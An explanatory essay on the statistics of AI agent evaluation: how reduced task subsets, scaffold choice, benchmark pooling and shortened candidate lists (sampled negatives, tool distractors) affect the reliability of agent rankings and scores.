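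At median prices, running an agent on six HAL benchmarks costs about $720, and the filter saves about $447 of that. The savings begin only after several agents have run every task. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents give usable pass rates and about 15 give stable ones. If ten agents run a new benchmark in full and ten more run 42% of it, the total cost is 29% lower than if all 20 had run it in full.

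The Terminal-Bench results are the most convincing. That benchmark launched in October 2025 with 50 agents and gained 51 more in three and a half months, some using one of 17 kinds of scaffold that the first 50 had not. The filter had a ρ of 0.975 when predicting each new agent from the earlier ones. But random subsets of Terminal-Bench also averaged 0.98 across the schemes, so this is evidence that 39 tasks with five runs each can rank a varied group of agents, not that the filter chooses those tasks well.

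### Shared runs raise the correlation

In Ndzomga's tests, an agent's runs on the chosen tasks count toward both its subset score and its full score, so a lucky success raises both. The cross-validation keeps the new agent's results out of the choice of tasks, but it doesn't remove this overlap.

The effect can be large. Suppose a group of agents all have the same ability, with a 50% chance on each of 21 tasks and a 10% chance on each of another 29. Any difference between their scores is luck, so their ranking on the 50 tasks is meaningless. If results on different tasks are independent, the correlation between the subset score and the full score is the square root of the subset's share of the total variance:

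√(21 × 0.25 / (21 × 0.25 + 29 × 0.09)) = 0.82.

Even if luck alone produced the full benchmark's ranking, the 21-task subset would reproduce it with a correlation of about 0.8. The filter kept the same number of tasks on SWE-bench, where ρ was 0.92. Much of that agreement probably reflects real differences in ability between agents, but luck alone could produce a high correlation. The correlation due to luck is higher with the filter than with random sampling, because mid-range tasks have the most variable results. With 21 tasks chosen at random from 50, it would be √(21/50), or about 0.65.

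The overlap is harmless if the evaluator only wants to estimate the result of one full pass. If she wants to know which agents are better, she should compare the subset score with fresh runs or with tasks outside the subset.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) compares model rankings on two sets of tasks that don't overlap. The benchmark has 160 public and 80 private tasks covering eight dimensions of teamwork, such as sharing information and handling conflict. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, and ran six of them again with more reasoning effort, which gave 24 entries. The public and private rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.88. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of entries in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so without ties, 0.88 means 94% of pairs were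 in the same order.

Wu and colleagues also used greedy search to choose a short version with 40 public tasks, five from each dimension, which needs 17% of the runs. On the entries used to choose the tasks, the short version had a τ of 0.95 against the full ranking, and its scores were off by 2.3 points on average. When they repeated the search with half the entries and tested the resulting subset on the other half, τ was 0.90 and the average error was 3.4 points. Random subsets with five tasks from each dimension had a τ of 0.88 and an error of 3.7 points.

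Choosing the tasks barely improved the ranking and reduced the score error by only 0.3 points. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the two halves could include the same model at different reasoning settings. The random 40-task subsets agreed with the full benchmark about as well as the 160 public tasks agreed with the 80 private ones. Forty tasks can't measure teamwork better than 160 of the same kind, so the runs that the subsets share with the full benchmark probably account for some of their agreement.

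### Close agents are the hard part

A subset can have a high rank correlation and still misorder many neighboring agents. Suppose a subset ranks 20 agents but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on. Every agent, including the winner, is in the wrong place. Spearman's ρ is still 0.985, and Kendall's τ is 0.89, because the subset orders all the remaining pairs correctly. Adding a few very weak agents would raise both correlations without making the subset any better at comparing the leaders.

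The teammate benchmark has this kind of spread. Its entries score between 19 and 82 points, but the top two are only 2.8 points apart, less than the short version's average error of 3.4. Some of that error shifts all the scores together and doesn't affect the order, but the rest can, so the short version is a weak basis for naming a winner.

In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) developed a measure for this problem, the minimum detectable accuracy difference. It is the smallest gap in full scores at which a subset puts pairs of models in the right order at least 80% of the time. They calculated it for Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks, two other selection methods and random sampling, using published results from up to 470 models on question-and-answer benchmarks. In each of 50 trials, they randomly split the models into one group for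 choosing questions and another for testing the choice.

Careful selection helped when only ten questions were kept. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the smallest detectable difference between models was 20 points with random sampling and still 12.5 with tinyBenchmarks. Anchor Points did best at this size, but no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. At around 250 questions, random sampling became competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and the smallest detectable difference was 2 points or less.

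Similar models are harder to rank. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on the full MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, no method could rank two models correctly 80% of the time unless their scores differed by at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs differed by 5 points or less. The subsets could still rank many of these pairs correctly, since even a random guess is right half the time. With 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs were still too close for most methods to rank correctly 80% of the time.

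This also explains why small subsets often seem to identify the top models well. In the 25-question test, the best model was more than 5 points from two thirds of the others, while a model in the middle was that far from only one third. A subset can place the best model near the top without being able to distinguish it from the second best.

These models answered each question once, without tools or a scaffold, so the exact thresholds don't apply to agents. The comparison is still discouraging for agent benchmarks, because five of Ndzomga's eight have fewer than 100 tasks in total, below the 250 questions at which random sampling caught up with the selection methods. At that size, selection can help most, but close agents are also hardest to separate.

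### Are rankings more defensible than scores?

Ndzomga argues that evaluators should report rankings from a reduced benchmark because even scores on the full benchmark are misleading. Benchmark tasks are a convenience sample, some have faulty graders, and a score mixes the model's ability with the scaffold's. But if these problems multiply every agent's score by the same positive number and add the same constant, the ranking stays the same.

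Dropping tasks can have this effect. Suppose a benchmark has 30 tasks that every agent solves, 30 that no agent solves, and 40 in the middle that only some agents solve. Agent A solves 24 of the middle tasks and agent B solves 10. Their full scores are 54% and 40%, but on the middle tasks alone they score 60% and 25%. The gap grows from 14 points to 35, but A is ahead either way. Each full score is 30 plus 0.4 times the subset score, so the evaluator can convert one to the other.

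The order can change when a new agent solves tasks that earlier agents couldn't. Agent C solves 22 of the middle tasks and five of the hard ones, for a full score of 57%. It beats A on the full benchmark but loses to A on the subset, 55% to 60%. A major advance would look like this, so a subset chosen from old results is least dependable for the most important results. Ndzomga recommends a full run after a large jump in capability, which seems the right precaution.

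Other distortions can affect some agents more than others. If an automatic grader, like the one for CORE-Bench Hard, rejects correct answers mainly from agents that use an unusual method, it changes the ranking as well as the scores. Ndzomga acknowledges that some scaffolds suit particular models and that the data can't explain why the rankings stayed stable despite this. The reliability of rankings also depends on whether they compare models or complete systems, which the next section examines.

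Differences between agents are often safer to report than absolute scores because some errors cancel, but this doesn't guarantee a valid ranking. A buyer who needs an agent that succeeds at least 90% of the time also learns little from a ranking, because the first-place agent may still fail most of her tasks. Ndzomga advises against using the filter for claims about absolute capability. If a reduced evaluation must report a score, it should be the predicted full score with an interval, since the raw score on mid-range tasks is on a different scale.

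### Faults that the subset inherits

All these tests treat the full benchmark as the standard of accuracy. If the full benchmark is flawed, a subset that matches it perfectly reproduces its flaws. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes the same point about graders. When several graders judge a distorted record of what an agent did, their agreement doesn't make the judgment valid. Benchmark flaws are common, and Caban cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found faulty tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks and faulty scoring in seven of the ten.

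Faulty tasks tend to cluster among the hardest ones. Suppose 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, so every agent fails them. Another 50 tasks are sound but too hard for current agents. Only 5% of the benchmark is faulty, but a third of the 75 unsolved tasks are. That share rises as agents improve. Once they can solve 40 of the 50 hard tasks, 25 of the remaining 35 unsolved tasks, or 71%, are faulty. A subset made only of tasks that agents usually fail could then mostly measure flaws in the benchmark.

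Wu and colleagues found a milder version of this when they checked their grading. They read all 315 failing runs in their benchmark's two safety dimensions, which cover resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. Grading errors had caused 19 of these failures, and they corrected them before scoring. The 19 were 6% of the failures but less than 1% of all runs in those dimensions. When most agents pass, each wrong failure changes the failure rate proportionally much more than the pass rate.

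The 30–70% filter removes tasks that are impossible because of a fault, which is one reason to prefer it to a set of hard tasks. But it also removes sound tasks that only a future agent could solve, because pass rates alone can't distinguish the two. It can also keep faulty tasks that agents sometimes pass. A simulated environment can cause a less obvious fault. According to Caban, Seshadri and colleagues found that, compared with real customers, simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. These errors might partly cancel on the full benchmark, but a subset of moderately difficult tasks would keep only the overestimates.

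Filtering by pass rate can also change what the benchmark measures. In Wu's benchmark, at least 95% of the entries passed each of 28 tasks, 26 of which belong to the two safety dimensions. These 28 tasks do little to rank the models, so the filter would remove them all. But the safety tasks may be the ones a buyer cares about most, since a single failure could mean that an agent agreed to something dangerous. The short version takes five tasks from each dimension, which keeps safety in the benchmark but makes it somewhat worse at ranking models.

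Benchmark designers can check the tasks themselves instead of relying on pass rates. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for scenarios in which two agents work together while each protects private information. A language model removed scenarios that the agents could complete without real interaction or that the privacy rules made impossible. People then validated the 100 scenarios in the main benchmark, and an additional dataset contains 1,476 more.

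In the main results, when GPT-5.1 started, the pair completed the task without breaking a privacy rule 54% of the time, averaged over four partner models. The averages were 30% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 20% for LLaMA 3.3 70B and 18.5% for Qwen3-32B. With 100 scenarios, the standard errors of the last two averages are between 2 and 4 points, depending on how similar each model's results are across partners. A new set of similar scenarios would very probably leave GPT-5.1 first, but it could easily reverse the order of the last two.

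## What testing with one scaffold leaves unknown about a model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar turn-based games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) explains that the two scores come from different scaffolds. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

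| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. At high effort, switching scaffolds alone changed the score by 45 points. Effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about three with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to differ. An evaluator who used only the Provider Adapter would therefore conclude that effort hardly matters.

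Mixing scaffolds also distorts comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the right comparison is with Astra's best score on that harness, 62.7%, which is still far higher. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported large gains for GPT-5.6 Sol from retaining reasoning and condensing conversations.

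ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with its provider's own features. Astra's score from either one alone does not show how it would rank with other scaffolds.

### Signal for one claim, error for another

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the variation in scores into parts and asks which parts matter for a given claim. *MedicalHarness* (2026) applies a simple version to agents:

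score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + model–scaffold interaction + run-to-run error.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that in HAL's SWE-bench results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%, respectively. Both models lost 34 points, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points. A scaffold effect that changes every model's score equally does not change their ranking.

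The gap between the scaffolds was nearly 48 points for o4-mini, so o4-mini lost about 14 points relative to the other two models. This is an interaction, because the size of the change depends on the model. Interactions can reorder models even when every model uses the same scaffold. With 50 tasks, some of the 14-point difference may be luck.

Tasks add further parts. Some tasks are harder for every agent, and some suit particular models or scaffolds. Whether each part is signal or error depends on the claim:

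- For a buyer choosing a complete system, the model effect, the scaffold effect and their interaction are all signal, because she will use that pairing.
- For a ranking of models, only lasting differences between models are signal. The scaffold effect cancels if all models use the same scaffolds, but the interaction is error.
- For a claim about a model's score itself, such as whether it exceeds a safety threshold, the scaffold effect and the difficulty of the tasks are also errors, because either can push the score across the threshold.

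The same reasoning applies to other test conditions. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the information they gave their coding agents affected scores more than model size did. Extra time helped only agents with enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

### Why more tasks cannot replace a second scaffold

Hardy and colleagues give this formula for the reliability of a ranking of models:

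reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_IM²/n_i + σ_MA²/n_a + σ_e²/(n_i n_a)).

It extends the earlier two-part variance formula from a single agent to a comparison of models. Here n_i is the number of tasks and n_a the number of scaffolds. The terms are:

- σ_M² is the variance of lasting differences between models, averaged over tasks and scaffolds.
- σ_IM² measures how much the models' relative strengths change from task to task. More tasks reduce its effect.
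- σ_MA² measures how much their relative strengths change from scaffold to scaffold. Only more scaffolds reduce its effect.
- σ_e² contains the remaining variation, including luck in a single run and cases where one model happens to do well on one task with one scaffold. More tasks and more scaffolds both reduce its effect.

Suppose the model–scaffold variance equals the variance between models, with σ_MA² = σ_M² = 1, σ_IM² = 2 and σ_e² = 10.

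| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.75 |

With two scaffolds, the task terms shrink toward zero as tasks are added, but σ_MA²/2 remains, so reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67. Testing with four scaffolds on 50 tasks gives a better ranking than testing with two on 500, and takes a fifth as many runs.

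### Ten models in seven scaffolds

The cleanest way to measure the interaction between model and scaffold is to run every model in every scaffold, but few studies do. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in each of seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. Agents earned partial credit for the parts of each task they completed.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in six of the seven scaffolds, but the order of the models below it varied much more. Among the eight models that ran through their providers' services, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with Codex and last with OpenClaw. Kimi-K3 came last with Claude Code and tied for third with OpenCode.

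An analysis of variance on these eight models' published scores gives a variance of 1.7 squared points between models and 3.4 for the model–scaffold interaction. The reliability of a ranking from one scaffold is therefore 1.7/(1.7 + 3.4), or about 0.33, for this set of tasks. Averaging over all seven scaffolds raises the reliability to about 0.78.

Some of the 3.4, and perhaps much of it, is run-to-run luck, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task. When they used some of the tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, average scores on the remaining tasks were almost the same as with one scaffold for every model, although the share of tasks with full credit rose by about 2.5 to 2.7 points. A ranking from one run in one scaffold is unreliable whether the cause is luck or a true interaction between model and scaffold. Repeated runs would reduce the error from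 luck, but accounting for an interaction would require testing more scaffolds.

Small studies of scaffolds have the same sampling problems as other small evaluations. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks, but the estimated noise from a single run was two tasks.

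*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents follow banking conduct rules, using 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model in a scaffold with a reviewer, at 93.6%, and the least compliant in one where it had to search for the policy, at 82.1%. The evidence that scaffold effects differed between models was only suggestive (p = 0.07), and the paper treats the changes in rank as a warning rather than a precise ordering.

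### What the HAL data support

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 29,923 HAL runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. They also analyzed 13 benchmarks from Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks drawn from 29 benchmarks. The table gives their median reliability estimates for HAL.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks | Ranking complete systems |
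| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| TAU-bench airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
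| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. USACO and Online Mind2Web have the most tasks but are among the less reliable benchmarks for ranking models. The most reliable, CORE-Bench Hard, has only 45 tasks.

HAL usually pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark, and the resulting differences between systems count as signal. These differences spread the systems widely and raise the average reliability, so the high reliability values for complete systems do not mean that a benchmark can separate its top two agents.

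Hardy and colleagues describe the limit on what extra tasks can achieve as applying to the observed scaffold coverage, but their variance estimates fit the table only if each model is tested with one scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, they attribute 11.3% of the variance to models and 1.6% to the model–scaffold interaction, which implies a limit of about 0.88 with one scaffold and 0.95 with the three in the data. The table lists 0.892, which is closer to the one-scaffold value. By the same formula, a second scaffold would raise the limit from 0.55 to 0.71 on SWE-bench, but only from 0.15 to 0.27 on Online Mind2Web.

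They also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how well two scaffolds agree on the order of models when both use the same tasks:

inter-scaffold reliability = (σ_M² + σ_IM²/n_i) / (σ_M² + σ_IM²/n_i + σ_MA² + σ_e²/n_i).

The numerator here includes the model–task term because a model that happens to suit the chosen tasks will benefit in both scaffolds. The median estimate was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) and 0.151 for Online Mind2Web (0.004 to 0.577). On Online Mind2Web, two scaffolds could therefore produce nearly unrelated rankings or agree moderately well.

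These intervals are wide because the data contain few scaffolds. Each benchmark has two or three, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds were each run on only one benchmark. On USACO, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so the estimate of how scaffolds reorder models there depends heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions. The formula also treats the scaffolds as a sample of the scaffolds people might use, although developers often build a scaffold alongside the benchmark it runs on.

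The reliabilities are on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences between scores near 0% or 100%. This matters most for SciCode, where every model scored below 10%. SciCode's high reliability does not mean that percentage scores separate the models well. Hardy and colleagues found that the percentage scores were less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark, with reliability close to zero on several.

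Good evidence shows that a ranking from one scaffold can be misleading and that adding more tasks often won't correct it. The exact reliability of each benchmark is much less certain.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

A model's advantage may also be specific to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues fitted a joint statistical model to results from nine benchmarks. They projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

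Their variance estimates explain most of the gain. The variance of lasting differences between models was about 0.61 in squared log-odds. Another 0.27 came from models being better on some benchmarks than others, 0.30 from scaffolds suiting a model on one benchmark but not another, and 0.13 from scaffolds suiting a model everywhere. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, reliability is

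0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.30 + 0.13) = 0.46.

Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which gives a reliability of 0.76. It does not reduce the 0.13 for general model–scaffold variation, so reliability with one scaffold cannot exceed about 0.82, however many benchmarks are used. Across the 95% interval for that variation, this limit ranges from about 0.62 to nearly 1.

Pooling could also save money. Hardy's team estimates that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full HAL set, and would give a reliability of about 0.71. This projection from the fitted model ignores the cost of setting up more benchmarks. The Harbor-Index data showed the same general pattern, but each benchmark in that analysis had only three to eight tasks.

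As an outside check, the team compared HAL rankings with four other agent benchmarks. Rankings based on the estimated model effects had an average Kendall's τ of 0.79 with the outside rankings, against 0.46 for rankings based on simple averages of HAL scores. Agreement improved on all four benchmarks, but with only six to 20 models per comparison, every 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

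Pooling different kinds of tasks is useful only for a claim about varied agent work. A buyer who needs a coding agent wants to measure a model's particular strength at coding. Adding web-navigation tasks would give her a more reliable estimate of performance across varied work, but she would do better to pool several coding benchmarks.

### When the model matters more than the scaffold

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, at a cost of more than $300,000. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold.

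One reason is the choice of models, since Shi and colleagues deliberately included weak and strong ones, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. In the Harness-Bench scores, adding one weaker model, Gemma-4-31B, to the eight provider-run models raises the reliability of a single-scaffold ranking from 0.33 to about 0.77. But the scaffolds are still no better at separating the original eight. A weak entry raises the rank correlations of subsets in the same way.

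The 5.2 ratio also compares average effects, which don't measure how much a scaffold changes the ranking of models. If one scaffold adds ten points to half the models' scores and subtracts ten from the rest, its average effect is zero, but the ranking may change completely.

The study's design also makes it hard to measure how changing the scaffold reorders models. All eight models ran in Terminus-2, and each also ran in its own provider's scaffold. No GPT model ran in Claude Code, for example, so the data can't separate the quality of Claude Code from how well it suits Claude. The study is strong evidence that changing the scaffold does not usually turn a weak model into a strong one, but it is weaker evidence about which of two similar models is better.

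### A small subset can preserve the wrong ranking

Small subsets of tasks often reproduce a benchmark's ranking well, as they did in Ndzomga's tests. Shi and colleagues found that three representative tasks per benchmark recovered the ranking of systems with an average correlation of about 0.92. Hardy and colleagues drew 500 random samples of tasks from HAL. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the average correlation with the full-data ranking of models was 0.932.

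These correlations show that the subsets retain most of the information in the full ranking, but not that the full ranking puts the models in the right order. If a scaffold favors one model on most tasks, it will favor that model in the subset too, and the two rankings will agree. The correlation rises further when both rankings use the same runs, as in Ndzomga's tests. Even so, the top model on 15 tasks per benchmark was also the top model on the full data only 83% of the time, and models moved an average of four places between the two rankings.

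Reliability is the square of the correlation between measured scores and the differences between models that persist across scaffolds. Online Mind2Web's reliability of 0.148 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only 0.38. Even a subset of tasks that perfectly reproduced the benchmark's full ranking would be a poor guide to which model is better with other scaffolds.

An evaluator who saves money by running a small subset of tasks could therefore spend some of it on a second scaffold. In the joint model's estimates, running 15 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks with one scaffold gives a reliability of about 0.73. Doubling the number of tasks raises this to 0.74. Running the original tasks again with a second scaffold requires the same number of runs as doubling the tasks, but raises reliability to 0.82.

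## How a shorter list of options changes an agent's score

To save money, an evaluator might cut a catalog of 1,000 tools to the right tool and nine others. This makes each task easier, partly because a random guess is more likely to be right.

Suppose an agent knows the right tool on half the tasks and guesses at random on the rest. It scores 50.5% with 100 tools, 55% with ten and 60% with five. A second agent that knows the right tool on 60% of the tasks scores 68% with five tools, so a ten-point difference in knowledge becomes an eight-point difference in score.

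The short list also tends to leave out the tools the agent is most likely to confuse with the right one. Suppose four of the 1,000 tools are near-duplicates of the right tool. If the evaluator picks the nine other tools at random, the list includes at least one near-duplicate only about 4% of the time.

In a large catalog, the agent or a separate search system has to find the right tool before the agent can choose it. An evaluator who always puts the right tool on the shorter list removes that step and the failures it causes.

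### Ranking one item against 100 others

Researchers who build recommender systems have studied this problem most closely. A recommender ranks a catalog of items, such as films, for each user. To test it, the evaluator hides an item the user chose and checks how high the recommender ranks it. Ranking the whole catalog is slow, so many researchers ranked the hidden item against a small sample of wrong ones, called negatives. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) reports that the original test of BERT4Rec, a well-known recommender, used 100 negatives.

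Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, summarize their 2020 finding that such a test can put recommenders in the wrong order. If the right item ranks r-th among N items, r − 1 of the other N − 1 items are above it. A negative drawn at random therefore beats it with probability

p = (r − 1)/(N − 1).

With m negatives drawn independently, the number that beat the right item follows a binomial distribution. The right item lands in the top k of the short list if at most k − 1 negatives beat it, which has probability

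P(hit) = Σ C(m, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(m − i), summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

The table gives this probability for a catalog of 10,000 items, with 100 random negatives and hits counted in the top ten.

| True rank among 10,000 | Chance of a hit in the sampled test |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% |
| 100 | almost 100% |
| 500 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 45% |
| 1,500 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% |

Ranking in the top 10 among 101 items corresponds roughly to ranking in the top 1,000 of the full catalog. The sampled test and the full test therefore measure very different things, even though both report a "top-10 hit rate".

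Suppose agent A always ranks the right item 100th, while agent B ranks it first in 40% of cases and 5,000th in the rest. In the full test, A scores 0% and B scores 40%. In the sampled test, A scores almost exactly 100%, because on average only one of the 100 negatives ranks above the right item. B still scores 40%, because about 50 negatives rank above the right item whenever B ranks it 5,000th. A therefore scores far higher than B in the sampled test, even though B would be much better for a user who sees only ten recommendations.

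Repeating the test with new negatives doesn't remove the error, because the error is systematic. Krichene and Rendle compared real recommenders on film ratings and found that the sampled scores varied little between repetitions. On measures that give more weight to high ranks, the worst recommender would still have scored highest in the sampled test.

The winner can also depend on the number of negatives. Krichene and Rendle give an example with three recommenders and 10,000 items, scored by the average of 1/rank. The best recommender in the full test scored about ten times as high as the other two. It came last with 99 negatives and first with about 500.

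One common measure, the AUC, avoids this problem. It is the share of wrong items that rank below the right one, and a random sample of wrong items estimates that share without bias. A does have the higher AUC, 0.99 to B's 0.70. But moving the right item from 101st to 100th raises the AUC as much as moving it from second to first, so the AUC is a poor measure for a user who sees only the top of the list.

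The formula assumes that the evaluator draws every negative with equal probability. The BERT4Rec test drew popular items more often, so it would need a different formula. The formula also assumes that the ranking of any two items doesn't depend on what else is on the list. That holds for a recommender that scores each item separately, but a language model reads all its options together and may rank the same two differently when the rest of the list changes. The formula is therefore only an approximation for agents.

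### Correcting a sampled score

Krichene and Rendle's simplest correction converts the rank on the short list, r̃, into an estimate of the full rank:

estimated rank = 1 + (N − 1)(r̃ − 1)/m.

The evaluator then applies the measure to the estimated rank. With 10,000 items and 100 negatives, each negative ranked above the right item adds about 100 places to the estimate, so only a first place on the short list counts as a top-ten hit. Agent A's item comes first when none of the 100 negatives ranks above it, which happens about 37% of the time. The corrected hit rates are therefore 37% for A and 40% for B. These rates order the agents correctly, but A's true hit rate is zero.

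A hit rate calculated from the estimated rank is biased, even though the estimated rank itself is unbiased. Krichene and Rendle also propose choosing a value for each rank on the short list to minimize the sum of squared bias and weighted variance. This gave better estimates in their experiments, but the evaluator has to choose the weight. Corrected scores usually vary more between samples than uncorrected ones, although they gave the right order more often. Krichene and Rendle still advise avoiding sampling where possible, since only the full ranking removes the bias completely.

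*Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) calls the remaining problem a "blind spot". When an item is ranked against 100 others sampled from 10,000, first place shows only that it is probably near the top 100 in the full list. No formula can recover its exact position, because the sample doesn't contain that information.

Their remedy is to double the sample of negatives whenever the right item comes first, stopping when another item beats it or the sample reaches a set limit. With 400 negatives, agent A's item would still come first only about 2% of the time, while B's top-ranked items would always stay first. In experiments by Li and colleagues, this method gave much better estimates than a fixed-size sample for the same average number of negatives. It saves less sampling for a very good recommender, because most of its items keep coming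 first and need the largest sample.

### Similar tools are harder than random ones

*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of wrong options affects agents. Each of its 400 tasks requires an agent to call a tool using details from earlier conversations. The agents combined Qwen2.5 models with various memory systems. In one test, the agent chose from one, two or five tools. The wrong tools, or distractors, were either random or those closest in meaning to the right tool, such as a booking tool when the task needed a search tool.

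| Tools on the list | Accuracy with random distractors | Accuracy with similar distractors | Accuracy from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 78.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 69.75% | 20% |

With random distractors, the agent solved only four fewer of the 400 tasks when it had five tools to choose from instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With similar distractors, it solved 99 fewer. An evaluator who used only random distractors would have concluded that the agent was very good at choosing tools.

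A random sample of tools, like a random sample of films, can leave out a wrong option that outranks the right one. If an agent slightly prefers just one wrong tool among 1,000 to the right one, nine random distractors will include that wrong tool less than 1% of the time. Using the tools most similar to the right one as distractors keeps the comparisons that matter most. But five similar tools don't replace the full catalog, because accuracy was still falling as the number of tools rose from two to five.

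The effect on completed tasks was much smaller, because the agent usually got the details wrong even when it chose the right tool. With similar distractors, the share of calls with the right tool and all the right details fell from 18.25% to 14.25%. If a better memory system fixed the details, choosing the wrong tool would reduce the number of completed tasks by more.

### What happens as the catalog grows

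Studies of larger catalogs also suggest that the number of tools matters less than which tools they are. *SPRING-5* (2026) tested an automatic method for repairing faulty tool documentation with one, five and ten tools in view. Results differed no more between sizes than between two runs at the same size. The tools were deliberately dissimilar, and the paper notes that closely related ones would be a harder test.

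In a much larger test, *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that a model shown every tool chose correctly 92.4% of the time with 15 tools but only 78.2% with 640. The longer list made the choice itself harder. Lucky guesses explain less than one point of the drop, since a random choice from even 15 tools is right only 7% of the time. With Alibaba Cloud's own tools, the descriptions no longer fit in the model's context window once there were 752 or more tools.

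Agents' scores don't always fall steadily as they get more tools. *EarthVerse* (2026) gave agents between six and 170 tools to answer scientific questions about the Earth and natural hazards. The agents scored 9.8 points lower with all 170 tools than with six, but the scores didn't fall at every step in between. The six basic tools included Python and a search tool, so the agents could already do a lot. Many of the added tools offered other ways to do the same analysis, with different assumptions about units or variables, and agents sometimes combined results that weren't comparable.

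Catalog size can also change which method looks best. *ToolSearcher* (2026) used the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct to test ways of finding tools. With 4,000 tools, a basic retrieval method scored 0.331 on the Match measure, ahead of the 0.299 scored by a method that searched over several turns. With 8,000 tools, the basic method fell behind, 0.248 to 0.256. The second gap is small and may be chance, but the basic method's lead had clearly shrunk.

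A short list can also hide the benefit of an improvement. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) added up to 150 tools to an agent's list, some related to the task and some random. Performance fell 29% less with rewritten descriptions than with the originals. A test with only the original few tools would not have shown this advantage.

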